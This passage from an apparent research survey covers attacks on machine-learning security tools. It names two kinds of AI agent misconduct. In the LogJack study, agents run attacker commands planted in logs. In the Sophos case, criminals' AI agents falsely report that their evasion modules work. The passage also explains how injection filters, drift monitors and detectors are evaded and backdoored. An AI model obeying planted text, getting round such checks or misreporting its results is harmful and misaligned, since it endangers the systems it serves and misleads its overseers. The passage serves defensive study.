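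Searching for attack text works best on messages like FRUITSHELL's, which attackers copy word for word. It works less well on the text that Choi and colleagues wrote, because a search would have to distinguish a false product description from millions of true ones. Defenders can also read hidden newsletter text in an email, but they may not be able to tell that it is an attack, because every sentence in it may have come from a real company.

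### Agents that can act

Besides giving a wrong verdict, an agent with tools can carry out an attacker's instructions. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested this with agents that read cloud system logs, diagnose faults and run commands to fix them.

An attacker can easily get text into such logs, because programs often include a user's input in the error message when that input causes an error. Shah wrote 32 fake log entries and similar records containing harmful commands, most of them disguised as the official fix for a fault. The commands would, for example, give an account more privileges, send data to an outsider or download and run a program. Each of eight models read every entry five times, making 160 trials per model. Shah's software intercepted every command before it could do damage.

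| Model | Ran the attacker's command exactly | Same, when told only to investigate and report |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

Commands that looked like routine maintenance were more effective than obvious ones. GPT-4o never followed a crude override in five trials, but it ran a command that cited a made-up company procedure in all five. Devstral's output justified running another command on the grounds that the logs documented the solution.

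Detecting an attack didn't always prevent harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected the planted text in 115 of its 160 trials and never ran the attacker's exact command, but in 31 trials it ran another command that Shah classed as dangerous. In one case, Gemini identified a command as suspicious, removed the part that sent data to an outsider, and ran the rest, which changed a setting on a live system.

Some of these errors occur without an attacker. Shah also gave the models ten harmless log entries, and Llama ran dangerous commands in 44% of those trials. The attack's high success rate on Llama is therefore partly due to the model's tendency to run whatever commands it finds in a log.

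The test also included two commercial products meant to stop such attacks. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, which scans text for prompt injection, detected one of the 32 malicious entries, and Google's Model Armor detected none. Both recognised the same commands when Shah removed the surrounding log format. Shah suggests that the filters learned to recognise blunt commands, and that timestamps and error codes make the text look routine. When he reported the problem to Google, the company replied that its bug reward programme does not cover bypasses of its AI safety filters.

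Shah built the agents himself, gave them broad powers and didn't test any commercial debugging agents, which may have fewer tools. Some of the models were already old when he ran the test in April 2026. The percentages are therefore closer to an upper limit for current products than to a typical result. Security agents face the same problem, though. For example, a false log entry could lead an agent that can block internet addresses to block a company's own mail server.

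ESET warns that agents often call outside software to unpack or decode suspicious files, and that attackers could also hijack those calls to spread or run malware, according to ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026).

### Planting text against attackers' agents

Defenders can use the same weakness against attackers who rely on AI agents. In 2024, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese presented Mantis, a system that sets up decoy services and hides instructions in their replies. An AI agent that breaks into a decoy may follow the instructions and get stuck in an endless set of fake folders, or even open a connection that gives the defender access to the attacker's machine. Mantis succeeded in more than 95% of their tests. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) applies a related idea to stolen documents.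 It proposes hiding markers in a company's files to counter malware that sends the files to an outside language model for analysis. Such defences depend on how much freedom the attacker gives the model. Talos found malware called CLOSEDQUORUM that has four commercial models vote on its next step, but they can only choose between stealing data, injecting code and making the infection permanent. Planted text might change the vote, but it couldn't make the malware do anything other than those three things.

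## Why attempts are effectively certain

Someone will almost certainly plant another comment in a script or hide another newsletter in a phishing email, though nobody can predict who. Attackers gain when a detector misjudges their behaviour. Trying takes little effort, and they can often practise on their own copy of the product and copy tricks that worked for others. These points are broadly true, but they have exceptions that affect how much defenders should worry.

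### Opponents with something to gain

Most machine learning models classify things that don't try to fool them. Hoffman (2021), in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of a model that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. The model will make mistakes, but wolves won't try to cause them. A malware author who discovers a similar shortcut in a detection model has every reason to exploit it.

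Hoffman also imagines the developer of a self-driving car choosing between two systems. One crashes once in a million miles, while the other crashes once in 100,000 miles but is harder to fool. The developer can reasonably choose the first if few people have both the means and the motive to fool it. Tricking a stranger's car might cause a terrible crash, but hardly anyone would profit from it. The developer of a malware detector can't reason this way, because the model's whole purpose is to recognise what adversaries do.

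Business software varies in the same way. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) points out that people are less likely to attack a model that a company uses only internally than a fraud detector that deals with the public.

Attackers need opportunity as well as motive, and in cybersecurity they can probe defences constantly. An enemy army has a strong motive to fool an autonomous weapon, but Hoffman notes that military encounters are episodic and that military capabilities change more slowly.

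Some malware isn't designed to fool current models, because old programs keep circulating for years after criminals wrote them. Attackers want to avoid getting caught, and fooling the model is only one way to do that. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password gives a file scanner nothing to score, and another might pick a victim with no detector.

### The cost of practice

A sender loses almost nothing when a filter blocks a phishing email. Finding a method that works can take longer, but not necessarily very long, since the Cylance bypass took a week of work.

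*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) analysed a 2021 contest. Contestants had to alter the code of ten phishing pages so that each page looked the same but each of seven detectors gave it a phishing probability below 0.1. Four teams succeeded with every page against every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

The contest ranked these teams by queries, which is also how researchers often measure the effort an attack takes. But the team with 608 queries was one person who finished on day 12, while the winners were two people who finished on day 42. The winners had waited to see how others were doing, so the 42 days overstate their work. The team with 9,982 queries probably automated most of them and may have spent little effort. The contest was also easier than many real attacks, since contestants could see exactly how suspicious the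 detectors rated each page.

Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who thinks the expensive part of attacking is building a tool that produces diverse attacks with no obvious features in common. A single attempt may be cheap even if producing successful attacks steadily is expensive.

Attackers can buy a security product and practise on their own copy, failing as often as they like without alerting the eventual victim. Hoffman cites a Recorded Future report that a unit of the Chinese military was buying foreign antivirus software, probably to find ways to defeat it.

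This isn't possible with every system. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system "invisible" if its ordinary users may not know whether, when or why the model reacted. Their example is Facebook's four-layer spam defence. The first layer checks for automated activity, the second for illegitimate access and the third for abnormal behaviour, and only the last examines the content of a post. Spammers usually can't tell which layer stopped them. Facebook may also respond differently to the same post at different times, and the first layer blocks attackers who send many queries in a short time.

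For network intrusion detectors, which are also hard to probe, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites earlier research that describes simple changes to traffic as the most practical attack, because they require no queries or knowledge of the model. A lack of feedback should therefore make attacks on these systems less successful, but it does little to prevent attempts.

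### Learning from other attackers

Hoffman observes that attackers learn from one another's successes and failures. Because of transfer, what they learn about one model may also help them against another that does the same job. A company therefore can't assume it is safe just because nobody has probed its detector.

Unrelated people have copied FRUITSHELL's comment into their own scripts, which shows how easily a trick can spread even without good evidence that it works. But defenders also learn from published tricks. A criminal with a really good method has a reason to keep it secret, because wide use gives security companies more chances to notice it. The methods that spread furthest may therefore be relatively crude. Attackers would still be making attempts with them, even if fewer succeeded.

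### Many attackers with weak motives

Even if each attacker is unlikely to try, the chance that at least one will can be very high. If $n$ groups each have an independent chance $p$ of trying in a given year, then

$$P(\text{at least one attempt}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If 1,000 groups each have an independent 1% chance of trying to attack AI used in cybersecurity, the chance that at least one tries is 99.996%. With 200 groups, it is 87%. These inputs are made up for illustration, but an attempt can be very likely even if any given group is unlikely to be interested in machine learning.

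The formula gives every group the same chance of trying, which is unrealistic but, if anything, makes the result too low. If ten of the 1,000 groups are certain to try and the other 990 never will, the average chance is still 1%, but an attempt is guaranteed.

The assumption of independence is more of a problem. Groups use the same tools, read the same research and respond to the same market changes, so they may all become interested at once or all stay away. Suppose that in half of years each of the 1,000 groups has a 2% chance of trying, and in the other half none of them tries. Each group's average chance is still 1%, but the chance of at least one attempt in a given year is only about 50%. If each group's chance is instead 1.9% in half of years and 0.1% in the other half, the chance of at least one attempt is about 82%.

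The calculation therefore can't establish near certainty without a reason to rule out quiet years. The best reason is that people keep finding attempts. Spammers were already disguising their messages from filters two decades ago, and the malware samples with text aimed at AI tools date from 2025 and 2026. The incentives would have to change a lot for all these attempts to stop.

### A criminal laboratory

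In May 2026, Sophos found an attacker systematically testing malware against endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which monitor a company's computers and help its staff respond to attacks. Sophos's *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*, published in June, describes the virtual machines (simulated computers) used for the tests. One ran Sophos's software, another ran CrowdStrike's, and a third had no such protection, for comparison. The attacker also developed malware to get past Microsoft's Windows Defender.

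About a dozen AI agents helped with the work through Cursor, a commercial programming tool. One agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, set the rules for the others. The agents had instructions to read published security research, pick out techniques, reproduce them in the laboratory and report the results. The attacker ended up with nearly 80 software modules for testing more than 70 evasion techniques. Humans still directed the work and reviewed the results.

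Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) reports that the agents cut weeks of work to days, and that the same operator later stole data and deployed ransomware. The use of published research shows that attackers learn from defenders as well as from each other.

It is much less clear how well the techniques worked. The agents first reported a high failure rate, but after several rounds of changes they reported that almost all the modules got past the products. Sophos found that the recorded test output did not necessarily support this. According to Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion*, Rafe Pilling, Sophos's director of threat intelligence, thought hallucinations had probably contributed to the discrepancy. Like many security teams, the criminals apparently had an AI tool that confidently reported false information.

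The case is good evidence that criminals work hard to get past products that contain AI. It is weaker evidence of adversarial attacks in the strict sense, because Sophos doesn't report that the attacker targeted the products' machine learning models rather than their rules and signatures.

Sophos discovered the laboratory because one of the machines had registered under a customer's account and the software on it flagged files in a test folder. Sophos calls the case unusual because the attacker had left the whole framework on a device its analysts could examine. A more careful criminal might test on a machine that sends nothing back to the vendor, so the number of laboratories that companies discover is a poor guide to how many exist.

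### Attackers who don't compute gradients

Apruzzese and colleagues challenge much of the research on evasion. They argue that real attackers mostly guess, use simple tricks or exploit weaknesses that have nothing to do with machine learning. For example, an attacker might use a stolen access token, which lets software into an account without a password. Attackers have no reason to use a sophisticated method if an easy one works.

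Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for adversarial attacks. It then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, but "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. Practitioners didn't seem worried. Berlin, for example, asked why his company should prioritise adversarial examples when plenty of more common attacks already got past detection.

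The researchers then examined the phishing pages that Vassilev and colleagues later cited as real adversarial examples. A commercial detector had analysed hundreds of thousands of pages in July 2022 and marked 9,174 as uncertain. From these, the researchers picked out 100 likely attempts to fool it. The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20), and some pages combined several tricks. Phishers have used methods like these for decades to stop software from reading text in images.

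As far as anyone can tell, none of this required attackers to compute gradients. A finished page seldom shows how its author made it, and Apruzzese and colleagues' slides for a 2023 conference talk gave "We cannot prove it (yet)" as the answer to whether real attackers do.

A logo blurred to fool a detector is an adversarial input whether or not the attacker used a gradient. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that real adversaries try to evade machine learning detectors and sometimes succeed. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that attackers can also use trial and error instead of a gradient.

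So the objection leaves intact the claim that people will try, but it weakens some others, including the idea that a success rate from a white-box experiment predicts what a typical criminal will achieve. It is also a good argument against spending much of a security budget on defending against sophisticated attacks while simple ones still work. In 2020, the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples. Apruzzese and colleagues' evidence doesn't suggest a share anywhere near that.

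The phishing study can't provide a better estimate of the share because it covered only pages that the detector marked as uncertain. It therefore missed attempts that fooled the detector completely and attempts that the detector confidently recognised as phishing.

Attackers can also avoid the model altogether, for example by phoning a victim, which an email filter can't stop. Sophos cites figures from the security company Mandiant in which fraudulent phone calls were the second most common way into a victim's systems, at 11%, while phishing emails accounted for 6%. As filters improve, some attackers will probably switch to calls, and others will try harder to get past the filter.

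### From an attempt to harm

An attempt somewhere can be certain even when an attempt against a particular company is unlikely, and the two are easy to confuse. If attackers make ten attempts a year, each against one of 100,000 companies chosen at random, a particular company has about a 0.01% chance of being targeted that year.

A bank or a defence ministry is a more attractive target than a bakery, and should expect some attackers to study its defences specifically. A mass phishing campaign may still reach the bakery, and a small company can also suffer because it uses a popular detector that someone has learned to evade. An attempt in any given year is likely for organisations that receive a lot of email from strangers, but the evidence doesn't support a single probability for all organisations.

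Whether an attempt succeeds depends on the defences. MalGuise's results, for example, varied widely across commercial antivirus products. Getting past a detector is also only part of an intrusion. Hoffman points out that the attacker has to succeed at a series of steps, so the saying that attackers only need to be right once applies better to a laboratory than to a real operation. An intruder with an 80% chance of passing each of five independent stages would get through all of them only about a third of the time.

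Hoffman wrote in 2021 that research attacks on malware classifiers rarely posed a real threat, because the altered malware stopped working or other tools caught it. The first reason is now weaker, because later experiments kept far more of the malware working. The second still holds where a company has several kinds of defence.

A successful evasion may also do no damage. The recipient of a phishing email may ignore it, or the malware may land on a computer with nothing worth stealing. Suppose 20 attempts a year reach a company, 10% of them get past its detector, and 5% of those cause harm. Each attempt then has a 0.5% chance of causing harm. If the attempts are independent, the company has roughly a 10% chance of at least one harmful incident that year. The attempts may not be independent, because an attacker who finds a method that works is likely to use it again.

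Raff and colleagues define a company's risk as the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost, so the size of the harm matters as well. A missed malicious file might take one company an afternoon to clean up, while at a hospital it could shut down the computers that doctors need to treat patients.

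## Hardening a detector while keeping it up to date

Adversarial training, in which developers train a detector on disguised malware, makes evasion harder but usually reduces the detector's accuracy on ordinary files. Developers also have to keep retraining the detector because of concept drift, and ordinary retraining can undo part of the protection.

### Training on disguised malware

Ordinary training looks for the model settings that produce the smallest errors on the files as they are. Adversarial training looks for the settings that do best on the worst version of each file:

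$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' \in \Delta(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big) \Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the detector with settings $\theta$, and $y$ is the correct label for a file with features $x$. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the detector's output is, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data. $\Delta(x)$ is the set of altered versions of the file that an attacker could make. The attacker picks the version with the highest loss (the inner maximum), and the developer adjusts $\theta$ to make the average of those losses as small as possible (the outer minimum).

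Developers can't try every version in $\Delta(x)$, so they run an attack and train the detector on the versions it finds. The detector learns to resist that attack, and how well it resists others depends on how much of $\Delta(x)$ the attack explored.

McFadden and colleagues hardened seven Android detectors with REPLICANT, their attack that learns which pieces of harmless apps to add to malware. They gave it full access to each detector, since developers have full access to their own models. In each of 15 rounds, they trained a new attack policy against the current detector, collected the disguised apps that got through during that training, and retrained the detector with those apps added. With a fixed amount of attack training per round, the attack found hardly any new examples after five rounds because the detector had become so hard to fool, so they doubled the amount every five rounds.

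They also hardened the same detectors with Pierazzi and colleagues' method, which adds the pieces that lower the score most. They then tested both sets of detectors against white-box versions of both attacks. The table shows the average attack success rate, counting only malware that every detector caught before modification.

| Attack in the test | Hardened with REPLICANT | Hardened with Pierazzi and colleagues' method |
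|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 62.4% |
| Pierazzi and colleagues' method | 16.3% | 35.6% |

On average, training on REPLICANT protected the detectors better against Pierazzi and colleagues' method than training on that method did. McFadden and colleagues think this is because Pierazzi and colleagues' method always picks the most effective pieces, so the detector trains on the same few tricks repeatedly, while REPLICANT tries many combinations as it learns. But one neural network hardened with REPLICANT still let through 51.2% of the malware disguised by Pierazzi and colleagues' method. A linear detector hardened with Pierazzi and colleagues' method gained practically nothing, and both attacks still succeeded against it at least 99.9% of the time.

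Other work also supports adversarial training. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* reports that adding correctly labelled adversarial files to the training data reduced evasion on both datasets it used, although many of those files could fool only weaker detectors. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* found that changing a few bytes in a file could fool a neural network that Gmail's malware detection partly depends on. Relatively simple defences raised the network's robustness by 75%, even against an attacker who used a lot of computing power to train more models in exactly the same way.

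Published defences have a poor record. Hoffman describes a 2020 study in which researchers defeated 13 defences presented at leading conferences, although the developers had tested each one against repeated attacks.

### What robustness costs

Hoffman's model that recognises wolves by the snow in the picture also shows why robustness can reduce accuracy. If a developer trains the model to ignore snow, nobody can fool it by adding snow to a picture of a husky. But snow was useful evidence, because it appeared more often in the wolf pictures. Without it, the model has to rely on harder distinctions and makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures.

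The toy malware detector from earlier has the same problem. It gives a weight of 2.0 to the randomness of the bytes, 1.5 to imports for injecting code and −1.5 to ordinary text, and it raises an alarm when the total is above 1.8. An attacker got malware past it by adding text, so suppose the developer removes the text feature. A harmless installer full of compressed data, with values of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9 for the three features, used to score $1.6 + 0.3 - 1.35 = 0.55$. Without the text feature it scores 1.9 and causes a false alarm. Raising the threshold to 2.0 would let the installer through, but it would also let through any malware that scores between 1.8 and 2.0.

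In most uses of machine learning, the developer has to weigh everyday errors against the risk of an attack on the model. Hoffman points out that in security, everyday errors include missed attacks, so the developer is choosing between kinds of threat. One of his examples is a model that detects malware communicating with its operators' servers. Training it on disguised traffic can make it better at catching disguised malware traffic but worse at catching undisguised malware traffic.

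The right choice depends on who is likely to attack the customers. A vendor whose customers mostly face opportunistic criminals has good reason to focus on common malware. If the same product protects a government network, an attacker may have studied the model and be looking for the weakness the vendor accepted. Hoffman also warns that hardening a model against artificial examples that differ from real attacks may leave it more vulnerable than before.

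Hardening reduces some detectors' performance much more than others'. In McFadden and colleagues' study, hardening with REPLICANT cut the average F1 in the first month after training from 80.4 to 74.8. Sec-SVM, the linear detector designed to spread its weights evenly, dropped from 78.7 to 60.8. The random forest lost only 1.5 points, and after hardening, REPLICANT got just 1.9% of malware past it.

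Over three years without retraining, the hardened detectors did slightly better on ordinary apps than the originals, with an average F1 of 29.5 compared with 26.7, though both scores are very low. McFadden and colleagues suggest that the disguised apps acted as extra varieties of malware, which helped most of the detectors recognise later varieties.

### Monotonic and certified detectors

Unlike adversarial training, some detector designs come with a guarantee. In a monotonic detector, the score never falls when a feature's value increases, so an attacker can't lower it by adding signs of harmless software. According to Hoffman, Microsoft's antivirus service was using three monotonic models in 2021, alongside other kinds of protection.

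The toy detector becomes monotonic once the developer removes the text feature, because both remaining weights are positive. But an attacker can still evade it by adding text, which makes the file as a whole less random. If the added text lowers randomness from 0.9 to 0.3, the score falls to $0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8$ and the malware gets through.

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, therefore require the features to be monotonic too. Suppose an attacker turns program $z$ into $z'$ using changes from an agreed list. If those changes can never reduce a feature, and the score $s$ never falls when a feature rises, then

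$$\varphi(z) \le \varphi(z') \quad \Rightarrow \quad s(\varphi(z)) \le s(\varphi(z'))$$

where $\varphi$ is the step from program to numbers. If the original file triggers an alarm, so does every version the attacker can make from it, however many changes they use.

Few features meet this condition. Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 by hand, including the number of sections and the number of imported functions, while EMBER uses thousands. Proportions are unsuitable because an attacker can dilute them by adding other content. A detector with so few features has trouble matching the accuracy of an ordinary one. Gimenez and colleagues say an earlier monotonic detector lost a lot of detection performance, and report a smaller loss for their own designs.

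The guarantee also covers only the changes on the list. The list was made on the assumption that the attacker doesn't have the malware's source code. That is reasonable for a criminal who rents finished malware, but the malware's author can remove an import and rebuild the program.

Gimenez and colleagues also prove that, conversely, any detector that resists a given list of changes is equivalent to a monotonic detector working on suitably processed features. So in principle, monotonicity doesn't have to reduce accuracy. The difficulty is finding the right processing. For example, an attacker might replace calls to one Windows function with calls to another that does the same job. This lowers the count for the original function but doesn't change the total for both, so the swap doesn't affect a detector that uses the total. They designed a neural network that learns such combinations from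 examples of attacks. Like adversarial training, it can learn only from the attacks in its examples.

Certified detectors guarantee that a verdict will hold against any change up to a certain size. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) uses randomised smoothing. The method makes 50 copies of a file's numerical features. In each copy, it sets about a fifth of the feature groups to zero and adds random noise to some of the remaining features. The detector judges all 50 copies and returns the majority verdict. A small change to the file is unlikely to overturn a large majority, and a statistical formula converts the margin into a radius, the size of change up to which the verdict should hold.

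Each verdict therefore takes about 50 times as much computation. Gimenez and colleagues raise the more basic objection that an attacker doesn't have to keep changes to a program small and can exceed the radius. They also say that randomised smoothing significantly lowered the accuracy of an earlier Windows detector.

### How drift helps the attacker

As a detector gets older, it misses more malware even without an attack. The malware it still catches also becomes easier to disguise. McFadden and colleagues tested this with the black-box version of REPLICANT:

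| Age of the malware | REPLICANT's attack success rate | Success rate with random choices |
|---|---|---|
| Same year as the training data | 70.0% | 46.2% |
| One year later | 78.7% | 58.9% |
| Two years later | 89.4% | 77.1% |
| Three years later | 95.4% | 87.6% |

These figures again count only malware that every detector caught before it was modified, so the rise doesn't come from malware that the detectors would have missed anyway. The last row covers only detectors trained on apps from 2021, because the data ended in 2024.

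A likely explanation is that the detectors give newer malware scores closer to the threshold, so an attacker doesn't need to lower them as far. After three years, adding pieces of code at random worked better than REPLICANT's learned strategy had on malware from the training year. A company that goes long enough without updating its detector therefore loses much of its protection against unskilled attackers as well as skilled ones.

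Even without an attack, the detectors trained on apps from 2021 missed 35.6% of that year's malware and 95.0% of the malware from 2024, so by 2024 attackers had little malware left that they needed to disguise.

### Five ways to update a detector

Retraining is the obvious remedy for drift, but it doesn't necessarily help against disguised malware. McFadden and colleagues compared five approaches over three years. In those that used retraining, the detector received new labels each month for the 400 apps it was least certain about.

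| Approach | Average F1 | White-box attack success | Black-box attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly retraining on new apps | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training at the start | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training at the start, then monthly retraining | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Both together at every update | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Monthly retraining nearly doubled the detector's F1 score but did little to stop the attacks, since the detector learned nothing about REPLICANT's disguises from the new apps. Adversarial training at the start stopped nearly all the attacks, but the detector became outdated almost as badly as one with no protection.

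A detector that was adversarially trained and then retrained each month kept up with new malware, but attack success rose to 19.4%, probably because each month's ordinary apps shifted the boundary that adversarial training had set. The best approach was to disguise some of each month's new malware and add it to the same update. This lowered F1 by less than one point compared with ordinary retraining and kept the white-box attack's success rate at 0.6%.

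An important limitation of that result is that the attackers never changed. McFadden and colleagues trained the attack policies once and used them for three years, while the detectors went on learning. Even the "white-box" attackers knew the detector only as it was at the start. Attacks that could use the finished model's scores succeeded against the hardened detectors 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% in the first test. The two tests covered different periods, but most of the gap probably comes from the attacker's ability to adapt.

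Modifications that a detector hasn't trained on make a much bigger difference. In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors using only half of the available modifications, in this case pieces of harmless code. Attackers with the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time. The researchers then gradually gave the attackers the other half, and attackers with the full collection succeeded 91.3% of the time.

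This was a severe test, because it doubled the attackers' collection of modifications while the detectors stayed the same. Real attackers may add modifications more gradually, and developers who notice a new one can include it in the next update. But they can't train a detector on a modification they don't know about. The 0.6% is a fair estimate only if attackers keep using old methods rather than inventing new ones.

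### Protection against one attack at a time

Li and colleagues found a similar problem on Windows when they studied AdvDA, the detector that converts files into images and adapts every month. Each update combines a large collection of older files with 500 labelled files from the current month. One part of the model learns to describe both groups so similarly that another part can't tell which group a file came from. What the detector has learned from the older files should then carry over to the new ones.

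As mentioned earlier, a gradient attack fooled AdvDA every time, and MalGuise did so about 13% of the time. The researchers then trained several versions of the detector on one attack or the other. The table shows four of the nine versions they compared, with results averaged over five months and three false positive rates (0.5%, 1% and 2%):

| Attack used in training | Success of small gradient attack | Success of MalGuise | Detection rate on unmodified malware |
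|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Small gradient attack, on old and new files | 3.2% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| MalGuise, on new files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| MalGuise, on old and new files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Training against MalGuise gave no protection against the gradient attack. Nor did training on gradient attacks reliably help against MalGuise. Its success rate against the six versions trained that way ranged from 10.2% to 15.0%, and some versions did slightly better than the undefended detector while others did slightly worse. Li and colleagues attribute this to how differently the two attacks change the image.

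A stronger version of the same attack could break the defence. The detector in the second row let through 3.2% of malware when the attacker kept to the limit on pixel changes used in training, but 75.9% when the limit was four times as large. Training on the larger changes reduced that to 12.1%, but also cut the detection rate on unmodified malware to 57.5%.

The defence in the last row of the table did more harm than good. It lowered MalGuise's success rate from 5.1% to 3.2%, but it also reduced detection of unmodified malware by 32 to 44 percentage points, depending on the false positive rate. Each monthly update took 18.4 hours instead of about 15 minutes, mostly because the researchers had to run MalGuise on the whole collection of older malware. Li and colleagues attribute the drop in detection to their training set, in which disguised versions replaced the ordinary older malware. The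 model therefore learned from files that resembled neither normal old malware nor the new malware it had to catch. McFadden and colleagues avoided this problem by adding disguised apps and keeping the originals.

The attack success rates cover only malware that all nine versions of the detector caught. The weakest version caught so little that as few as 54 files were left in one month at the strictest setting, and they were probably the easiest to recognise. The gradient attack didn't produce working programs, so a company that expects attacks on real files would do best with the version in the third row, which reduced MalGuise's success with almost no loss in detection.

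Li and colleagues suggest running two detectors, one trained against each attack, and raising an alarm if either does. They haven't tested this. It would make the attacker's job harder, but the company would also get false alarms from both.

### Attacks on drift monitors

Companies can use a drift monitor to decide which files an analyst should examine and which to use for retraining the detector. The monitor flags files that differ from the training data, so it might catch disguised malware that the detector has classified as harmless. But the monitor is often a machine learning model itself, and attackers can try to fool it too.

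*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) describes attacks on a malware detector paired with one of two monitors, CADE or Transcendent. In most of the tests, the monitor picked the 500 most unusual files each month for an analyst, who would recognise any malware among them. The attacker therefore had to make malware look harmless to the detector and ordinary to the monitor. The attacker knew a tenth of the training data, used it to build substitute models, and looked for a single change to apply to all their malware. On Windows, they could change only 17 of the 2,381 features, and could only increase their values.

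Larger changes worked better against the detector alone. With a neural network as the substitute, the success rate on Windows malware rose from 77.7% to 100% as the researchers relaxed the limit on changes. These rates count all the malware in the detector's original training set, including any it already missed.

With CADE added, larger changes could make the attack less successful. CADE compresses each file's features into a few numbers and measures their distance from the centres of the harmless and malicious files. A modest change moved malware towards the harmless centre, but a very large one produced feature values unlike any in the training data, so CADE flagged the file as unusual and sent it to the analyst.

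Transcendent was easier to fool with large changes. It treats a file as typical if the file is far from the boundary between malicious and harmless, on the side where the model has placed it. An attacker who changes malware enough to put it far on the harmless side therefore fools both the detector and the monitor. A monitor that represents data the same way as the detector is likely to make the same mistakes, and the attack worked especially well on Windows when Transcendent used the detector's own internal calculations instead of a separate model.

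The researchers also tried planting a backdoor with correctly labelled harmless files that contain a trigger, as in Severi and colleagues' attack. The monitor selects these files for retraining because they look unusual, and so helps to add them to the training data. On Windows, 100 poisoned files were enough to get between 87.1% and 100% of malware with the trigger past the detector alone, depending on the substitute model.

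Adding more poison sometimes backfired when the attacker also had to get past a monitor. CADE has to be able to reconstruct each file from its compressed numbers, so it needs to keep different files apart. Room near the harmless centre is limited, and as poisoned files accumulated, CADE moved files with the trigger further away, which made them look unusual again. The effect was strongest in a version that compressed each file to eight numbers. To isolate the effect of the poison, the researchers assumed that the attacker supplied every file added during retraining, which is much more control than a real attacker could expect.

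Other monitors don't judge individual files. They compare the overall pattern of the detector's scores with an earlier period, for example using the population stability index (PSI):

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_b (c_b - r_b)\,\ln\frac{c_b}{r_b}$$

The monitor divides the scores into ranges. For each range $b$, $r_b$ is the share of files that used to fall into it and $c_b$ is the share that does now. If the shares haven't changed, the PSI is zero. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means a negligible shift and a PSI above 0.25 means a major one.

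Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, tried to evade a Windows detector without disturbing this pattern. They used a gradient attack with full access to the model and added a penalty for making the modified malware too different from the original. The least disruptive attacks hardly changed the scores, but only about 3% of the malware passed as harmless, including malware the detector would have missed without an attack.

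Larger changes got more malware past the detector but were easier to notice. Without a penalty, raising the limit on each feature's change from 0.005 to 0.1 increased the share of malware that passed from 3.1% to 72.0%, while the average PSI rose from 0.10 to 0.51. With one kind of penalty that compared whole batches of files instead of individual ones, and a still higher limit, 94.9% of the malware passed at a lower average PSI of 0.33, though that would still count as a major shift. Acharya and Zhang changed only the rows of numbers that describe the files, so a real attacker, who has to produce working programs, might find it harder to evade the detector without being noticed.

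In another respect, their test made the attack easier to detect than it would be in practice. They compared a set of malware with the same set after modification, so every file was part of the attack. A company doesn't know in advance which files are malicious, so it has to monitor all of them together. The company that scans a million files a day, 100 of them malicious, gets 1,095 alarms. If an attacker disguised the 95 malicious files it normally catches, the number of alarms would fall to 1,000. With two ranges, one above the alarm threshold and one below, the PSI would be about 0.00001, which is far too small for the monitor to flag.

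## What an attacker does to the error rates

A detector's test score is an average over files collected in the past. It predicts future performance only if new files resemble the old ones, and attackers can choose which files they send.

### Average-case and worst-case error

Suppose the malware in a test set comes in 20 equally common kinds. A detector catches every file of 19 kinds and misses every file of the other, so its detection rate is 95%. An attacker who finds the missed kind and sends only that kind gets every file through, even though the detector hasn't changed and still scores 95% on the test set.

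Let $e(x)$ be 1 if the detector misses the malicious file $x$ and 0 if it catches it, and let $p(x)$ be the share of the test malware that $x$ makes up. An ordinary test measures the average-case error:

$$\sum_x p(x)\,e(x)$$

The worst-case error counts a file as missed if the attacker can make any version of it that gets through. If $\Delta(x)$ is the set of versions the attacker can make, the worst-case error is

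$$\sum_x p(x)\max_{x' \in \Delta(x)} e(x')$$

A malware detector can miss far more malicious apps when an attacker disguises them. DREBIN, for example, caught about 90% of unmodified malicious apps but none of those that Pierazzi and colleagues disguised.

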